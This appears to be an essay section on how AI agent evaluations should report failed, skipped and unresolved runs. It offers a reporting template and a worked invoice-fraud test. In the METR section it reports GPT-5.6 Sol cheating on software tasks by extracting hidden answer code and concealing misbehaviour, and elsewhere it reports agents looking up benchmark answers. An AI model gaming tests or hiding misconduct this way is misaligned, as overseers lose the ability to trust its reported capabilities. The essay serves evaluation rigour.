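Careful handling of unresolved runs helps readers little if the report gives only a percentage, as most do. In *Rollout Cards*, Masters, Liu and Albrecht (2026) audited the code of 50 popular projects for training or evaluating language models and agents. None reports the number of failed, errored and skipped runs next to the score. Most drop such runs without a visible count, and some include them in the score without saying so.

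Masters and colleagues also rescored saved results under different rules. Two scaffolds had run GPT-4o on SWE-Bench-Verified, and one left 50 of the 500 tasks without a submission while the other left 4. The gap between their scores is 15.6 points if missing submissions count as failures and 13.3 points if they are excluded. On τ-bench, grading the same tool calls differently changed scores by 16.9 points and reversed the order of GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. On two tests that need only a single answer, changing the rule changed scores by at most 1 point. Agent runs are more sensitive to these rules because evaluators have more choices about what to count, such as partial work or the final state of a database.

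### A template

Each line of this template lets readers catch a particular kind of error.

| Line | What to report | Error it would expose |
|---|---|---|
| Runs | Runs planned, started, graded and resolved | A grader that never ran, as happened on HAL |
| Causes | Unresolved runs by cause, for each agent and task | Refusals or crashes scored as inability |
| Scoring rule | The rule and the date the evaluators fixed it | A rule chosen to suit the results |
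| Scores | The result under at least two rules | A ranking that depends on the rule |
| Bounds | The lowest and highest scores possible, given the unresolved runs | A lead that the unresolved runs could reverse |
| Retries and limits | What the evaluators reran and how often; each limit and the number of runs that hit it | Selective reruns; a slow server that makes an agent look weak |
| Fallbacks | Runs in which another model took part, and their results | Credit for another model's work |
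| Versions | Model, provider and dates; scaffold, parser, grader and task set | A software change that looks like a change in the model |
| Transcripts | A random sample from each outcome | Wrong labels, and faults that no count covers |

A report should count graded and resolved runs separately. Liu suggests a format in which HAL's result for its Generalist scaffold would have read "accuracy 0.30, graded 51%", and few readers would have accepted the 0.30 without question. But a graded run can still be unresolved. If a harness gives every refusal a zero, a model that refuses every task will have 100% of its runs graded even though none were resolved.

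Retries can bias a score even when the rule for them seems neutral. Inspect can automatically repeat runs that end in an error, but UK AISI's *Handling Errors* warns about agent bugs that affect only certain inputs. Those inputs get extra attempts and so a better chance of success. UK AISI advises evaluators to check whether the repeated runs have different results from the others, and readers can check this too if the report lists the repeated runs separately.

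The report should state what time counts toward any time limit. UK AISI's *Setting Limits* explains that Inspect offers both a time limit and a working limit, which excludes time spent waiting for rate limits or shared resources. On a busy server, an agent could finish within the working limit but exceed the time limit.

Transcripts need to show who performed each action. In 68% of HAL's 2,334 public airline records, the list of the agent's actions includes some that the grader performed, so Liu recommends labelling every action with its source. Masters and colleagues propose adding a "drops manifest", which lists the runs and fields excluded from a score.

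### The template filled in

Suppose a company tests an agent that pays invoices. In each of 200 tasks, an invoice from a known supplier gives new bank details, a common sign of fraud. The agent is supposed to hold the payment and ask a manager, and paying into the new account counts as harm. The test uses fake money, and the agent gets one run per task.

| Line | Entry |
|---|---|
| Runs | 200 planned; 212 started, including 12 reruns; 192 graded; 120 resolved (coverage 60%) |
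| Resolved runs | 24 harmful, 96 safe |
| Unresolved runs | 30 unreadable tool calls, 18 timeouts, 14 refusals before opening the invoice, 10 stopped early, 5 infrastructure failures, 3 grader failures (total 80) |
| Scoring rule | Harm rate over resolved runs, with bounds; fixed on 2 November, before the first run |
| Scores | Resolved runs: 24/120 = 20%. All runs: 24/200 = 12% |
| Bounds | 24/200 = 12% to (24 + 80)/200 = 52% |
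| Retries | Each infrastructure failure rerun once: 12 reruns, of which 7 reached a grade and 5 failed again |
| Limits | 30 minutes of working time (18 runs hit it); 2 million tokens (none did) |
| Fallbacks | Another model took part in 10 runs, all safe; without them, 24/110 = 22% |
| Versions | Model as served on 10–12 November; scaffold 2.3; parser 1.1; grader 1.4; task set 1.0.0 |
| Transcripts | 24, with 3 drawn at random from each of the 8 outcomes |

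The 14 refusals are unresolved because the agent declined before it could see the new bank details. If it had opened the invoice, noticed the change and then refused to pay, the run would have counted as safe.

The evaluators also read the 30 unreadable tool calls. In 11, the agent was trying to pay, in 13 it was trying to ask the manager, and in 6 its purpose was unclear. Payments made up 46% of the calls whose purpose was clear (11 of 24), compared with 20% of the resolved runs. Adding these 24 runs to the resolved ones gives 35 attempted payments in 144 runs, or 24%, so leaving out the unreadable calls had made the agent look safer than it was. The bounds for all 200 runs are now 17.5% and 45.5%.

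The 20% figure is also subject to sampling error, with a 95% confidence interval of about 14% to 28%. The interval applies only to invoices like those on which the agent reached a decision.

The evaluators could defend this summary: "The agent paid 24 of 200 invoices with changed bank details, held 96 for approval, and did not show what it would do with the other 80. It paid in 20% of the runs that reached a decision. If all 200 had reached one, the rate could have been from 12% to 52%. At least 11 of the unreadable tool calls were attempts to pay, so fixing the format may lead to more harmful payments."

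The claim that the agent resisted fraud in 88% of tests would be indefensible, because that figure counts all 80 unresolved runs as resistance, including the five in which the infrastructure failed.

### METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol

In a June 2026 evaluation, the choice of scoring rule changed the result by a factor of more than 20. METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks to estimate its time horizon. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that this measures the difficulty of the tasks a model can do, not how long it can work. METR estimates how long each task takes a human expert and fits a curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from that length. The time horizon is the task length at which the predicted chance is 50%.

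GPT-5.6 Sol sometimes cheated, which METR defines as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using methods that the task forbids. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR detected cheating more often in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested in the same type of scaffold. METR calculated the model's time horizon in three ways.

| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
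|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

A run with cheating doesn't show whether the model could have solved the task honestly, so it is unresolved in a capability test. Counting such runs as failures assumes the model couldn't have and gives 11.3 hours, while counting them as successes assumes it could have and gives 270 hours, so the two figures serve as rough bounds. Excluding the cheating left METR with no data on several especially informative long tasks, and the resulting interval extended to 11,400 hours, or about five and a half years of full-time work.

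The test also has few tasks long enough to measure such a model. According to The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests more than any model before it*, only 5 of METR's 228 tasks are designed to take 16 hours or more. METR considers any measurement above 16 hours unreliable, and a figure of 270 hours depends on extending the curve far beyond the length of most of the tasks.

METR concluded that none of the three figures was a robust measure of the model's capabilities. It used other benchmark scores from OpenAI and the long-term trend in AI progress to judge that GPT-5.6 Sol was not significantly beyond the state of the art on software and research tasks. It did not believe that the model could fully automate AI research or met OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for AI self-improvement. METR's conclusion about risk therefore relies mainly on evidence other than the time horizon, some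 of which came from the developer.

The cheating is more informative about propensity. METR noted that the model had cheated and concealed misbehaviour, but cautioned that prompts and task wording can affect how often a model cheats. METR was reassured that the bad behaviour was fairly overt and that OpenAI had detected and shared such incidents, because this suggests that OpenAI would also notice more dangerous tendencies.

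A confidence interval covers random variation under one scoring rule, but not uncertainty about which rule to use. If METR had published only its standard result of 11.3 hours, with an interval of 5 to 40 hours, readers would not have known that another scoring rule could put the figure above 270 hours.

### What evaluators disclose now

HAL publishes each agent's accuracy, cost and token use, along with all its logs. Liu needed those logs to find the missing grades. But HAL did not publish the share of runs that were graded. Kapoor and colleagues also left out how long agents take, because HAL runs many at once and rate limits would make the times unrepresentative.

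A count of failures by cause would also be useful beside each HAL score. Kapoor and colleagues analysed logs from three HAL benchmarks and found that agents had met at least one obstacle in their environment, such as a crashing browser, in roughly 40% of failed tasks. They also point out that web benchmarks give a score of zero both to an agent that declines to answer and to one that leaks a user's credit card details.

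For version 4.0, Terminal-Bench published its time limit, its reasons for removing tasks, and the data from its runs. The announcement doesn't give the number of refusals for each model, so readers have to work out from the run data how much refusals lowered a particular score.

Inspect already has fields for most of the template. UK AISI's *inspect_ai.log* lists fields for errors that led to retries, the limit that stopped a run, any fallback models and software versions. Evaluators can also record who changed a log after the run, and why.

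Inspect's summary figures still need care. UK AISI's *Scoring Policy* gives an example with four runs: a correct answer, a wrong answer, an error during scoring, and a grader model's verdict that the software can't read. Inspect reports an accuracy of 50%, based on the first two runs, and records the other two separately. But if each task has several runs, the summary can hide unscored ones. With the default settings, Inspect counts a task with one correct run and one unscored run as a single success and reports zero unscored tasks. The unscored run shows up only in the scores for individual runs.

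UK AISI's *Log Files* describes an on-screen counter of refusals during an evaluation and an optional setting that logs each refusal as a warning. By default, Inspect saves the raw requests and replies only for the first few calls to each model and for calls that return an error, so an evaluator may need to turn on full logging before a run to diagnose a malformed tool call that occurs late in it.

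Developers publish system cards, which describe a new model's tests and risks. Anthropic's published results for Fable 5 included how often the fallback took over on Terminal-Bench and how the same weights scored without the extra filters. Vals AI's paired scores for that model showed the effect of counting refusals as failures. Such disclosures are valuable, but outsiders can't check the labels behind them without transcripts. Kirgis and colleagues argue that the public currently has to trust the benchmark results in model releases without evidence, and they want developers to release the logs by default, restricting access where necessary.

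### Rerun, regrade or reuse

When a benchmark changes, evaluators need to know which old scores they can still use. Terminal-Bench now indicates this with a three-part version number.

| Part that increases | What to do with old results | Typical changes |
|---|---|---|
| First (4.0.0 to 5.0.0) | Rerun the agents | New tasks; changes to prompts, tools or resources |
| Second (4.0.0 to 4.1.0) | Regrade the saved runs | A fairer grader; a closed loophole; an adjusted judge model |
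| Third (4.0.0 to 4.0.1) | Reuse the scores | Documentation; fixes to an unreliable reference solution |

Version 4.0 required reruns because it changed the time, memory and processor limits. Terminal-Bench also requires reruns when tasks are removed, although if that were the only change, an evaluator could instead drop the same tasks from the old results.

The rule is clear and avoids unnecessary reruns, but regrading can introduce new errors, as happened with τ²-bench's telecom scores. Every regrade should therefore come with a table of old and new scores, like the one τ²-bench provided for its banking tasks. Since version 2.0.0, τ²-bench has also shown old and new results on separate tabs, with a warning not to compare them. For corrections to published logs, Liu recommends including a list of known errors in the dataset, so that people who download it also get the corrections.

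A report should give the dates of the runs as well as the benchmark's version number, because the system being tested can change while its name stays the same. Anthropic, for example, added a filter to Fable 5 in July without renaming the model.

### Objections to fuller reporting

Publishing logs can spoil a benchmark, because agents can search them for answers. Kapoor and colleagues found eight cases in which agents working on one benchmark looked up the correct answer in a published dataset or paper. Logs may also contain hazardous instructions, trade secrets or personal data.

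Most lines of the template don't carry this risk. A count of timeouts, for example, doesn't reveal any answers. Kirgis and colleagues recommend removing identifying details from the transcripts and giving independent evaluators controlled access to them. Masters and colleagues suggest stating what is missing and why, and whether the published record is complete, redacted or restricted.

Controlled access can limit an evaluator's independence. OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve METR's post about GPT-5.6 Sol. METR says that it changed no conclusions as a result, but that OpenAI could legally have blocked any that depended on non-public information. METR therefore warns readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight. Evaluators working under such terms should state in their report who could have blocked it.

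A second objection is that publishing several scores makes it easier to pick the most flattering one. The company with the invoice agent could advertise the 12% and ignore the 20% and 52%, and Masters and colleagues acknowledge that their format doesn't prevent selective reporting. But an evaluator who publishes one score may also have calculated several and kept the best without readers knowing. If the report gives the counts of 24, 96 and 80, anyone can calculate the other rates. Choosing the main score in advance also helps, and Inspect lets task writers specify one. If the planned rule works badly, evaluators can publish the planned figure, the alternatives and the reasons for doubting them, as METR did.

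Labelling also takes a lot of work. METR runs each task six times, uses language models, keyword searches and manual checks to flag possible cheating, and has several people review the flagged runs. Including setup and restarts, an evaluation typically takes at least one to two weeks.

Much of the template needs no manual labelling. In the invoice test, software could classify 56 of the 80 unresolved runs: the unreadable calls, timeouts, infrastructure failures and grader failures. People would have to read the other 24, which were refusals and early stops. They would also have to read the 30 runs with unreadable calls to find out what the agent was trying to do. At ten minutes each, reading those 54 transcripts would take nine hours, and checking a sample of the resolved runs would take a few more.

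Larger evaluations can rely on samples and model judges. Kapoor and colleagues analysed 1,634 transcripts in detail, while HAL's results covered 21,730 runs. Kirgis and colleagues argue that having a model judge analyse transcripts costs less than further runs, because the judge reads each transcript only a few times, whereas an agent processes its growing history at every step. Evaluators who can't do this analysis can publish the counts their harness already records, such as how many runs started, received a grade or hit a limit.
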